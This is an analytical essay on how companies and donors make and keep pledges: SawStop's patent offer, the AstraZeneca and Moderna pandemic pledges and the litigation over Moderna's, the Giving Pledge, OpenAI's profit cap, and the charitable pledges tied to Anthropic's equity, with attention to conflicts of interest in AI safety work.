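On the day of a CPSC hearing, SawStop (2024) announced that it would dedicate US Patent 9,724,840 to the public when a rule requiring the technology on all table saws took effect. Anyone could then use the invention for free. According to the announcement, opponents of the rule had identified this patent as their "key obstacle" to offering safer saws. Matt Howard, the company's chief executive, said the rule's effective date was probably many years away. He called the offer an attempt at a "win-win balance" between the company's mission and its business responsibilities.

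The owner made the pledge in a press release and a statement at a hearing, and the announcement mentions no contract with CPSC or any rival. Rivals who spent money relying on the pledge might have been able to enforce it, under the reasoning Contreras applies to patent pledges meant to encourage adoption.

The patent was due to expire in 2033. If CPSC had published a final rule on the day of the hearing, it would have taken effect in February 2027, and the public would have gained about six years of free use. Each year of delay would have reduced what SawStop was giving up.

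The timing also created a risk for rivals. CPSC expected companies to need one to three years to redesign a saw, but SawStop would keep the patent until the day they had to comply. A company that used the patented invention in its new saw could have spent millions of dollars on it and then been unable to sell it legally if the government cancelled the rule in the final month. SawStop could have reduced this risk by giving up the patent when CPSC published the final rule, three years before it took effect.

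The offer also covered only one patent. CPSC staff had counted more than 100 issued to Gass by 2016, though that number exaggerates the obstacle because some had expired and not all of them matter for the standard. *Table Saws Might Still Require SawStop Like Safety Tech* (2023), a post on the trade blog ToolGuyd, reported that the two patents SawStop used against Bosch had expired and listed others about to expire. At the hearing, Howard said he knew of no other patents that would stop companies from developing the technology, and added, "We are not a gatekeeper." When commissioners gave him another chance to promise licences, he called the topic moot.

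Eleven weeks later SawStop sued Felder. Bloomberg Law's *Table Saw Maker Says Austrian Rival Infringes ‘Safety System’ IP* (2024) reports that the suit alleged infringement of three SawStop patents. The February offer had covered none of them. The *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) concludes that SawStop was "very much a gatekeeper" and that the rule would cost consumers substantially more than CPSC had been led to believe.

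The suit was especially awkward for CPSC because CPSC had cited Felder as evidence of competition. Felder's system works differently from SawStop's, so if the suit's claims were sound, designing around SawStop's patents would be harder than CPSC had suggested. No court ruled on the claims. Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG* reports that the companies settled at the end of July 2024 and the court dismissed the case permanently.

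Woodshop News' *Felder Brings K 700 PCS Sliding Table Saw to U.S. Market* reports that Felder now sells a saw with its own safety system in the United States, starting at $14,998. This is evidence against a complete monopoly, but a saw at that price is little help to someone who wants a bench saw for a few hundred dollars, and most of the injuries happened with saws in that part of the market.

### The rule's withdrawal

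In May 2025, President Trump removed CPSC's three Democratic commissioners, who had all voted for the 2023 proposal. The Supreme Court blocked an order reinstating them, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*. Feldman, the only commissioner who had voted against the proposal, became acting chairman.

In August Feldman announced that CPSC would drop the table saw rule along with several others. He said the agency would not adopt rules that reduced consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". He later said in *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman* that the proposal had risked a "government-sanctioned monopoly". The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register (2025)). To regulate table saw injuries, CPSC will have to start with a new proposal.

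SawStop's conduct supported the monopoly argument. The argument about foreign competitors was weaker. SawStop's parent is German, but so is Bosch, and CPSC research had found that most table saws for the American market came from overseas.

A better offer might not have saved the rule. CPSC withdrew it together with unrelated proposals on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, and the formal notice gives no reason specific to table saws. The National Consumers League's *CPSC Abandons Critical Safety Rulemakings, Leaving Consumers at Risk* attributed the withdrawal to politics. But the narrow offer and the lawsuit gave the rule's opponents an argument that even supporters of safer saws had to take seriously.

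SawStop owed the public nothing after the withdrawal, because the condition it had set was not met. It kept its patent but lost the larger market that the rule would have created. Other manufacturers could keep selling saws without the technology, and buyers could still get a cheap saw. The people whom the rule would have saved from injury lost the most, if CPSC was right about its benefits.

### Giving up a patent now or later

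SawStop could instead have dedicated the patent to the public in February 2024 without waiting for a rule. Any manufacturer could then have started work at once, and CPSC would not have had to rely on a promise.

Waiting for a rule before giving away a safety patent does nothing for safety. An early gift would bring safer products sooner if rivals would use the patent voluntarily, and would cost the owner very little if they wouldn't. Because manufacturers refused its technology early on, SawStop has some grounds for arguing that rivals won't adopt it voluntarily and that a gift therefore achieves nothing without a rule.

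The condition protects the owner's business. Without it, a rival might use the free patent to compete for customers who already pay extra for safety, while other companies kept selling cheap, dangerous products. SawStop would then have lost its main advantage without gaining the larger market that a rule would bring. Howard said the company invested heavily in safety innovation, and lost sales could have reduced that investment.

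An example shows why a company might prefer a conditional offer to either keeping its patent or giving it up outright. Suppose Quillmark, the invented seller of AI monitors, holds a patent on its monitoring method and supports a law that would require monitoring. It expects to gain $50 million from the law if it keeps the patent and $30 million if it gives the patent up. It thinks the law has a 20% chance of passing if it makes no offer, and a 40% chance if it either gives up the patent now or promises to do so once the law passes. If it gives up the patent and the law fails, it loses $5 million in sales to rivals.

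| | Gain if the law passes | Gain if the law fails | Chance of passing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no offer | $50 million | $0 | 20% | $10 million |
| Give up the patent only if the law passes | $30 million | $0 | 40% | $12 million |
| Give up the patent now | $30 million | −$5 million | 40% | $9 million |

Quillmark could truthfully say it was prepared to sacrifice $20 million for safety, while expecting the offer to leave it $2 million better off. Any conditional offer that raised the law's chances above one in three would pay for itself. Giving up the patent immediately would leave the company $1 million worse off than making no offer, so that choice would be better evidence that it cared about more than money.

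Nobody outside SawStop can fill in this table for the table saw rule. The company might have done badly, since larger manufacturers could have used the free patent to undercut it. But the example shows why a legislator should not treat a conditional offer as proof that a company has no financial interest in a law, since the offer may be part of how the company pursues that interest.

A conditional offer can still be useful, because a company may be unwilling to give up its rights for nothing and the public may gain from the bargain. To be convincing, Quillmark's offer would have to cover every patent that a competitor needs to comply with the law, including future ones. If the company wanted to charge for some of them, it should publish the price before the legislature votes. It should release the rights as soon as the law passes, so that rivals can prepare, and bind anyone who later buys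 the company or the patents. It should also state how much it expects to gain from the law after giving up the rights. In its announcement, SawStop did none of these things for the patents it kept, although Feldman had asked four months earlier whether it would license every patent essential to the standard, for free or on fair terms.

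## Pledges by drug makers, companies and wealthy donors

SawStop never had to give up its patent, because its pledge depended on a rule that was never adopted. During the Covid-19 pandemic, two drug makers made pledges that took effect immediately. AstraZeneca said it would sell its vaccine without profit, and Moderna said it would not enforce its patents. Both pledges lasted only as long as the pandemic, so each company stood to gain from deciding that the pandemic was over. The billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge promised to give away half their wealth, but they can put off most of the giving until they die.

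### AstraZeneca's vaccine

AstraZeneca developed its COVID-19 vaccine with the University of Oxford and committed to sell it at cost during the pandemic. The Financial Times later obtained a memorandum between AstraZeneca and a Brazilian manufacturer. According to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca puts a time limit on its COVID-19 'no-profit' pledge*, AstraZeneca could declare the pandemic over as early as July 2021, or extend the at-cost period if it judged that the pandemic was continuing. The decision was AstraZeneca's, though a spokesperson said the company would "seek expert guidance, including from global organizations".

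It was also unclear what "at cost" meant. The MSF Access Campaign, part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, pointed to reports that AstraZeneca could charge up to 20% more than its production costs. According to Science Chronicle (2021), the Brazilian deal covered 100 million doses for $300 million, or $3 a dose. If that price included the full 20%, AstraZeneca would have received $50 million more than the doses cost to produce. Without seeing the company's accounts for the vaccine, a buyer could not tell whether the extra money paid for expenses outside the factory or was profit.

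AstraZeneca kept the no-profit period going past the earliest end date. On 12 November 2021 it announced in its *Year to Date and Q3 2021 Results* that it expected to move the vaccine gradually to "modest profitability" as new orders arrived. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said Covid-19 was becoming endemic, meaning it would keep circulating as an established disease. Bloomberg News' *Astra moves to profit from vaccine as earnings fall short* (2021) reported that cases were rising in many countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) ended its global emergency in May 2023, almost 18 months after AstraZeneca's announcement.

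The change applied only to new business. AstraZeneca still had to deliver hundreds of millions of doses at no profit that year, and low-income countries could keep buying at cost under its agreement with Oxford, according to Fortune (2021).

The company's accounts offer a rough check on the no-profit period. RTÉ's *AstraZeneca makes over $1 billion in Q3 vaccine sales* reports vaccine sales of $1.05 billion in the third quarter of 2021, about 11% of total revenue. The vaccine added only one cent to core earnings of $1.08 per share, according to Aripaka and Burger (2021). If the vaccine had earned as much per dollar of sales as the rest of the business, it would have added about 13 cents. These figures are consistent with the promise. However, AstraZeneca decided which costs to assign to the vaccine, and a worldwide total doesn't show how much any one country paid above cost.

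The promise was probably expensive. Moderna, which had made no such commitment on price, expected to sell up to $18 billion of its vaccine in 2021, even after cutting its forecast, according to S&P Global (2021). Another competitor, Johnson & Johnson, was still selling without profit and planned to continue until about late 2022. A calendar date is harder for buyers and sellers to dispute than the end of a pandemic, although this one was approximate.

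AstraZeneca can reasonably say it kept its word, because it never promised to wait for the WHO to declare the emergency over. A government that had expected to buy booster doses at cost until then could just as reasonably feel misled.

### Moderna changes its pledge

Moderna, an American company, was still developing its first commercial products when it announced on 8 October 2020 that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the disease. It also offered to license those patents for use after the pandemic. Moderna knew at the time that other companies' vaccines might use technology it had patented.

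On 7 March 2022, in what it called an update, Moderna promised never to enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It said supply no longer prevented people in other countries from getting vaccinated, so it expected other companies to respect its patents there. They could buy licences on "commercially reasonable terms".

Later that year Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech, the makers of the rival vaccine Comirnaty, in the United States and five European countries. Moderna did not try to remove Comirnaty from the market and sought damages only for sales after the update, according to Klos (2025). Pfizer and BioNTech replied that the original pledge had allowed them to use the patents until the WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023.

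The companies disagreed by almost two years about when the pandemic had ended:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | AstraZeneca's earliest date for declaring the pandemic over; also the end of the pandemic in the UK, according to Moderna's later argument in court |
| November 2021 | AstraZeneca announces that it will earn a profit on new orders |
| March 2022 | Moderna limits its pledge to 92 countries |
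| May 2023 | The WHO ends its global emergency |

### What the English court decided

In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), the High Court agreed with Pfizer and BioNTech on several points but still allowed Moderna to withdraw its pledge not to sue. Moderna had argued that the pledge could not cover two companies that were already developing a vaccine and believed they were using their own technology. Mr Justice Richards disagreed, saying that it covered anyone making vaccines to combat the pandemic. A company can infringe a patent while believing that it doesn't, so it could still benefit from such a pledge.

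He also rejected Moderna's argument that the pandemic had ended in the UK in July 2021, when the country had more vaccine than it needed. He reasoned that a pandemic is a worldwide problem and does not end one country at a time. But the pledge gave no method for working out the end date, and a manufacturer producing large quantities every day would need to know exactly when it had to stop or pay. If he had to choose between the two sides' proposed dates, he preferred May 2023.

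That preference did not help Pfizer and BioNTech, because the judge found that Moderna had reserved the right to change its mind. The pledge ended with a long paragraph about "forward-looking statements". American companies add such paragraphs to their announcements because a 1995 law gives them some protection when shareholders sue over predictions that turn out wrong. Moderna's paragraph expressly listed its position on enforcing patents among these statements and called them "neither promises nor guarantees". The judge accepted that the wording was largely standard but thought a reasonable vaccine manufacturer would still have taken it into account.

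Pfizer and BioNTech also argued that the pledge had become a contract under Massachusetts law. The judge found that Moderna had made no offer, and that Pfizer and BioNTech had not accepted one or given anything in return. The two companies also conceded that they had not relied on the pledge when making their vaccine. They had agreed in July 2020 to supply the UK with 30 million doses, three months before Moderna announced the pledge.

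The court concluded that Pfizer and BioNTech had Moderna's consent from 8 October 2020 to 7 March 2022, and that Moderna could withdraw it without notice. The pledge therefore protected them for 17 months, but would have protected them for 31 if it had lasted until the WHO's date.

In the judge's view, the pledge was still useful because manufacturers could infer from it that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if asked. An AI developer that wants to use a patented monitoring method should likewise ask the owner for a signed licence before building the method into its systems. A public pledge makes the owner more likely to agree.

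Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, welcomes the court's recognition that the pledge had legal effect but thinks the judge gave too much weight to wording meant for shareholders. He thinks the pledge should have lasted until May 2023. He warns that other industries rely on patent pledges, and that companies will trust them less if owners can withdraw them at will. He also argues that Pfizer would have charged a different price if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty, which could count as reliance. That is plausible, but Pfizer and BioNTech had already told the court they did not claim to have relied on the pledge in making their vaccine. A company that could prove it relied on a pledge might do better.

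Later rulings left this outcome in place. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld one of Moderna's patents and agreed that Comirnaty infringed it. That December the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal (*BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others*, 2025). Those decisions concerned the patent's validity, not the pledge, and they allow Moderna to seek damages in separate proceedings. Goodwin (2025) reports that an American patent board invalidated two of Moderna's patents. This makes it hard to say how much Moderna gave up in 2020, since a company gives up very little by promising not to enforce an invalid patent.

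### How many signers kept the Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. By 2025 the pledge had 256 signers, counting each couple or family as one. It is not legally binding, and its organisers do not track what each person has given.

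In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) made their own estimates of the donations. They wrote the report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, and argue in it for higher taxes on wealth. Chuck Collins, the lead author, gave away his inheritance in 1986. They therefore have a position to defend, but they published their data so that others could check it.

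They took each signer's wealth from a list kept by the magazine Forbes, as it stood on 21 April 2025. For donations, they used foundations' tax returns, press reports and several databases of large gifts. They then calculated the share that each living signer had given away:

total gifts / (current wealth + total gifts)

Laura and John Arnold, for example, had given away an estimated $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left. They had therefore given away about 62% of the combined $7.69 billion.

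Collins and colleagues concentrated on Americans who signed in 2010, who have had the most time to give, and on American signers who have died:

| Group | Number | Average share given | Gave at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2010 and still billionaires | 32 | 17.8% | 1 |
| Signed in any year and since died | 22 | 43% | 8 |

The Arnolds are the one couple in the first row. The combined wealth of the 32 had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation, even though they had been giving money away. They would have had to give another $367 billion to reach half.

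The second row is the better test, because a living signer who has given 18% can still keep her promise in her will. *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) nonetheless claims in its headline that only 9 of the 256 billionaires "actually followed through". This count adds the Arnolds to the eight signers who gave half before or at their deaths, then compares the total with everyone who ever signed, although Collins and colleagues worked out shares for only the 54 people and couples in the table.

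### Problems with the count

The Giving Pledge told Lutz that the report relied on incomplete data and left out important kinds of giving, such as gifts to foundations. The complaint about foundations is mistaken, because Collins and colleagues count gifts to a donor's own foundation, which made up most of the Arnolds' giving.

The complaint about incomplete data is fair, and the report makes much the same point. Some donors give anonymously, and many use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose contributors don't have to be named. Others give through private companies that publish only what they choose. The true shares may therefore be higher.

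The 17.8% average for living signers also leaves out the people most likely to have given away a lot. Eleven of the 43 surviving signers from 2010 are no longer billionaires. Collins and colleagues estimate that seven of them fell below a billion dollars largely because of their donations. Some of those seven may have given away more than half of their wealth.

The formula also understates early gifts. Suppose a woman had $10 billion in 2010 and gave away half of it on the day she signed. If the other $5 billion then grew by 283%, she would have about $19 billion today, and the formula would put her giving at 21%. If she had instead kept everything until now and given away half, the result would be 50%.

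Whether the first donor has kept her promise depends on what "half" means. She gave half of what she had when she signed, but if the pledge covers half of everything she ever has, she would owe about another $7 billion. Giving early is better when a donor has a conflict of interest, because she no longer profits when the shares she gave away rise.

Another problem is that the formula for signers who have died, as the report describes it, counts a gift made in a will twice, once in the person's final wealth and again in her total gifts. A woman who gave nothing during her life and left 80% of her estate to charity would score 0.8 / (1 + 0.8), or 44%, and would appear to have broken her promise.

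Collins and colleagues seem to have counted some of the banker David Rockefeller's money twice. He was worth $3.3 billion when he died in 2017, and about $700 million of that went to charity, bringing his total giving to an estimated $1.7 billion. They put the share he gave away at roughly a third, which matches 1.7 / (3.3 + 1.7). Counting the $700 million only once raises it to about 40%. That is still less than half, but the same correction could move someone closer to the threshold past it, so more than eight people may have kept the pledge.

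Other figures in the report are inconsistent. It says that 8 of the 22 gave at least half and "the remaining 13" gave less, which leaves one person unaccounted for. It also values the 22 at a combined $43.4 billion when they died, but the 14 of them who signed in 2010 at $59 billion. These totals cannot both be right, because the 14 are part of the 22. Some estates were still unsettled when the report appeared.

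The count is generous because it includes gifts to private foundations, which received about 80% of the estimated $206 billion given by the signers from 2010. Collins and colleagues complain that such money may take years to reach a working charity, while the donor gets the tax deduction at once. In 2023, 44 foundations set up by the living signers from 2010 held $120 billion. The donors or their families often decide who receives that money.

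### What happened to the money

Albert Ueltschi's pledge shows how much the terms of a gift matter. Ueltschi, who made his fortune in aviation safety, signed the Giving Pledge a month before he died in 2012. He had already moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs, and his will left nothing to charity if no estate tax was in force when he died. The tax had lapsed in 2010 but had since returned, so charities received money. He gave an estimated $400 million in all, against a remaining estate of $2.1 billion. His public pledge mentioned helping other people but not the tax condition.

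The oil investor T. Boone Pickens gave away about $1 billion and was worth about $500 million when he died. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) lists him among the eight who kept the Giving Pledge. More than half of his donations went to Oklahoma State University, which caused some controversy by investing his gift in a hedge fund he controlled. A fund manager usually earns fees on the money he invests, so a donor in this position can profit from money he has given away.

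Buffett attached a more useful condition to his donations to the Gates Foundation. Each year the foundation had to spend the full amount of his previous year's gift, in addition to the 5% of its assets that the law required it to pay out. A revenue pledge could include the same condition, so that the money would not sit for decades in a fund the founder controls.

People can also give without signing a pledge. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor George Soros never joined the Giving Pledge but, by Forbes' estimate, has given away 76% of his wealth. It puts Buffett, who helped found the pledge, at 30%, although he has given more in dollars. Two cases are weak evidence, but they show why we can't measure the pledge's effect by adding up signers' donations. Some signers would have given as much anyway, and only about 13% of American billionaires have signed, so those who did may already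 have been unusually generous.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

These cases do not show how often companies keep their pledges, because pledges become well known when they involve large sums or end in court. Few reporters write about a small firm that pays a charity each year.

Suppose 1,000 companies make pledges and 950 keep them. Newspapers report 20 of the 50 broken pledges and 5 of the 950 kept ones. Someone relying on the news would conclude that companies broke 20 out of 25 pledges, or 80%, when they actually broke 5%. The share of broken pledges could also look too low if companies advertised the pledges they kept and quietly deleted the rest. A researcher discovered that Hitachi's environmental patent was missing only by comparing lists from different dates.

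A proper study would first list every pledge that a group of companies made in a given period, including those later removed from their websites. The researchers would decide what counted as keeping a pledge before they looked at the results, then check each pledge against payments, licences or court records. Collins and colleagues did something similar for individual donors, starting from a full list of the people who signed in 2010. This is difficult because, as they found, reasonable choices about whom to count and when to measure wealth greatly change the answer.

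Even with a full list, the estimate would be imprecise. If the 22 signers who have died were a random sample of all signers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would eventually keep the pledge would be 20% to 57%. They are not a random sample, because people who die within 15 years of signing tend to be older, and many of the youngest and richest signers made their money in technology. Signers also made promises about their own fortunes, so their record is a poor guide to what a company would do with its revenue.

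Researchers would also have to decide how to score promises that companies partly kept. Moderna did not enforce its patents against rivals for 17 of the 31 months between its pledge and the WHO's declaration that the COVID-19 emergency was over. AstraZeneca delivered its existing orders on the promised terms but charged more for new ones. Counting both pledges as broken instead of kept would greatly lower the share of pledges that a study found were kept.

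### Trigger, legal form and verification

The three main cases differ in what brought the obligation to an end or made it due, how binding it was, and who checked:

| Promise | Trigger | Legal form | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's no-profit sales | End of the pandemic, as judged by the company | Public commitment, with terms in separate agreements | Journalists and campaigners, with limited access to its costs | Profit on new orders from November 2021 |
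| Moderna's patent pledge | End of the pandemic, with no method for dating it | Public statement that reserved the right to withdraw | A court, after Moderna sued | Withdrawn for richer countries in March 2022 |
| The Giving Pledge | Death at the latest | Public statement | A think tank, using public records | At least half given by 8 of 22 dead signers, by its estimate |

Vague triggers appear to have mattered most for the vaccine makers. Each company could choose a date that suited it, and outsiders had no agreed date to hold it to. If either promise had named the WHO's declaration, an early exit would have been obvious. The Founders Pledge avoids much of this uncertainty because there is a record when founders sell their shares. Death is an equally clear trigger, but many signers of the Giving Pledge still fell short, so a clear trigger is not enough when nobody can demand the money.

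A pledge's legal form also seems to affect how binding it is. Moderna could withdraw because it had signed no contract with the companies that benefited. Newman's Own has less opportunity to withdraw because the foundation that receives its profits also owns it. But a contract protects only what it covers, and AstraZeneca's agreements did not stop it from charging more for new orders.

Verification has the weakest support of the three. The court examined Moderna's pledge closely, but only after Moderna had withdrawn it, so the examination could not have made Moderna keep it. The Giving Pledge's organisers have never published a running total of each signer's giving. Doing so might have embarrassed some signers into giving sooner, but no comparable group of billionaires has made the same promise under closer supervision, so there is no group to compare them with.

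The cost of keeping a promise could explain much of the pattern without any of these differences. Both vaccine makers kept their commitments to poorer countries when they changed their other commitments. Customers in those countries could pay the least, so neither company gave up much by continuing. AstraZeneca's commitment rested on an agreement with Oxford. Moderna had made only a public statement, but it chose to make its commitment permanent, so the agreement may not be why AstraZeneca kept its own.

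## Pledges made by AI companies and their staff

In the best-known pledges in AI, OpenAI limited what its investors could earn, and Anthropic's founders promised to give away most of their wealth. These pledges are relevant to safety tools because both companies are developers that also invent safety methods, test their own models and profit when customers trust the results. There is no well-known case of a company that mainly sells safety tools pledging its revenue, though a small one could have done so without attracting attention.

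### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) described the new company as "capped-profit", meaning that investors and employees could earn up to a limit and the non-profit would own everything above it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap would cost them nothing unless the company became extraordinarily successful.

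OpenAI's 2019 terms also included a form of recusal. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

The pledge specified a recipient and a trigger, but outsiders could not tell how much it was worth. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Weiss cites a rumour that returns on Microsoft's first $1 billion were capped at 20 times the investment. The post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* argues that OpenAI was better described as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with investors than as a "capped-profit company".

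The same post cites reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to about 619 times after ten years. An investment still below its cap would never reach it unless it grew by more than 20% a year. OpenAI had warned in its 2019 announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

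### What the non-profit received instead

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the non-profit's control of the company with a large shareholding and, reportedly, to remove the caps on investors' returns. According to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes, a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI lifting the cap within two years. The investors therefore had a financial interest in ending the pledge.

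Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. OpenAI revised it in May 2025 to keep the non-profit in control and completed the change on 28 October.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the rest. All now own the same ordinary stock and share proportionally in any rise in its value. This wording strongly suggests that the caps are gone, although Weiss treats their removal as an inference. Weiss also cites critics who complained that OpenAI had not disclosed details of the existing caps.

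The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. It pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the exchange by arguing that the non-profit now had a direct path to major resources before artificial general intelligence arrived. The non-profit would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", which includes technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Taylor did not say how long the non-profit would take to spend the money.

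Whether the non-profit got a good deal depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If the company pays out V trillion dollars, the non-profit would have received V − 1 trillion under the caps, or nothing if V is below 1. With its shares, it receives 0.26V trillion. The two amounts are equal when V is 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

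| Total paid out | Non-profit's share under the caps | Non-profit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

These figures leave out the warrant, any new shares that reduce the Foundation's percentage, and any other claim the non-profit had on profits under the old terms. The shares are worth more than the old claim on profits if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if it does as well as its founders hoped. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed investors and employees. If that expectation was right, the non-profit gave up most of an enormous surplus for a stake it could use sooner. OpenAI's defenders can argue that the surplus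 might never have existed, because investors were unwilling to supply enough money while their returns were capped.

The exchange also changed the non-profit's conflict of interest. Under the caps, it gained from OpenAI's growth mainly in the most successful outcomes. Now every change in the share price changes the value of its stake. If holding back a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the non-profit would lose about $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation. Its grants for AI resilience could create another conflict if they went to laboratories that evaluate OpenAI's models.

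The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, and OpenAI's mission makes "all of humanity" its beneficiary. Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, hired an independent financial adviser and spent more than a year on her review. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions she secured, including these:

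- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's usual risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

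The second condition is stricter than the balancing duty that directors of a public benefit corporation usually have. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance, though the list does not give the office a right to veto them.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the company. The overlap between the two boards supports his doubt. When the exchange closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had to remove only one of the seven from that board within a year. Most of the people deciding whether the Foundation should act against the company will therefore be the company's own directors.

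### Personal fortunes at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The company disclosed more about that wealth in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* reports from the filing that six of the founders each hold between about 240 million and 244 million shares.

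Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has 241.4 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If she gives away 80% of them, she will keep about $4 billion, which is still huge compared with any salary. A 10% rise in the share price would then earn her about $400 million. Eighty percent of the six founders' shares comes to about $97 billion.

Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who was on the board of OpenAI's non-profit in 2019, described an earlier version of her pledge while he was considering work on AI safety standards. He said she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity but none of her OpenAI equity, and that the pledge was not legally binding. He planned to disclose his conflict at the start of meetings unless he was sure everyone knew about it. He also said he might only advise, without formal powers, or might stay out of the field.

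This disclosure is good because it includes the percentage pledged, which company's shares are left out and whether anyone can enforce the promise. It also shows that the promise guaranteed little. If the other founders' pledges take the same form, any of them can change their mind and keep the money.

Some Anthropic employees have gone further. One wrote in an online discussion that he had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charities, the most Anthropic would match, and that he expected to donate most of the rest. He said the company matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to 50% of their equity, and donations from later employees one to one, on up to 25%.

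A company match can give a donor more reason to protect the share price. Suppose an early Anthropic employee owns shares worth $10 million and pledges half. He keeps $5 million, and his chosen charities will receive $20 million, including $15 million from Anthropic's match. If the share price rises 10%, he personally gains $500,000 instead of $1 million, but his charities gain $2 million. The pledge gives him less reason to protect the share price if he cares only about his own money, but two and a half times as much if he cares equally about the charities' money.

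The employee accepted that money pledged to charity can still bias him. But he argued that his own shares make little difference, because colleagues had pledged far more to similar causes and he already wanted those gifts to be worth a lot. He also said he had never noticed his equity influencing him when he argued for something that would cost Anthropic money. Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, a point Thompson also makes.

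A critic in the same discussion thought that anyone who judges whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. One remedy is to pay such staff the same total amount as their colleagues, but in cash. If they simply refused equity, they would take a large pay cut, which could push people who care about both safety and money into work on making models more capable. One argument for letting safety staff keep their shares is that their warnings may persuade colleagues more easily if they will lose money too.

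The employees' pledges are large enough to affect the organisations that receive them. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which retells a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic could add about $53 billion, depending on the share price. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with donations.

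Organisations that expect these gifts have an interest in Anthropic's share price until they receive the money and sell any shares they are given. METR avoids this problem by banning donations from such employees. An evaluator without such a rule could be assessing Anthropic's models while waiting for a gift whose value depends on how well those models sell.

Anthropic made a separate company pledge in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committing 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. UA.News puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share.

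The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says this lets it choose between different kinds of giving, such as donations to charities or direct payments to groups of people. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. But because Anthropic controls the fund, no independent recipient can object, as a separate foundation could, if the money is late or goes to projects that mainly help Anthropic's business. The extra 2% is optional, so the board breaks no promise if it never adds it.

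### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The employee with the binding pledge had said he had not yet had a chance to sell any shares. The listing makes the personal pledges easier to carry out because the shares now have a market and a public price.

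The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders agreed not to sell their shares for up to 365 days, and that most other holders agreed to wait up to 180. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The founders may therefore spend up to a year deciding how fast to build and release new models while each still owns shares worth around $20 billion.

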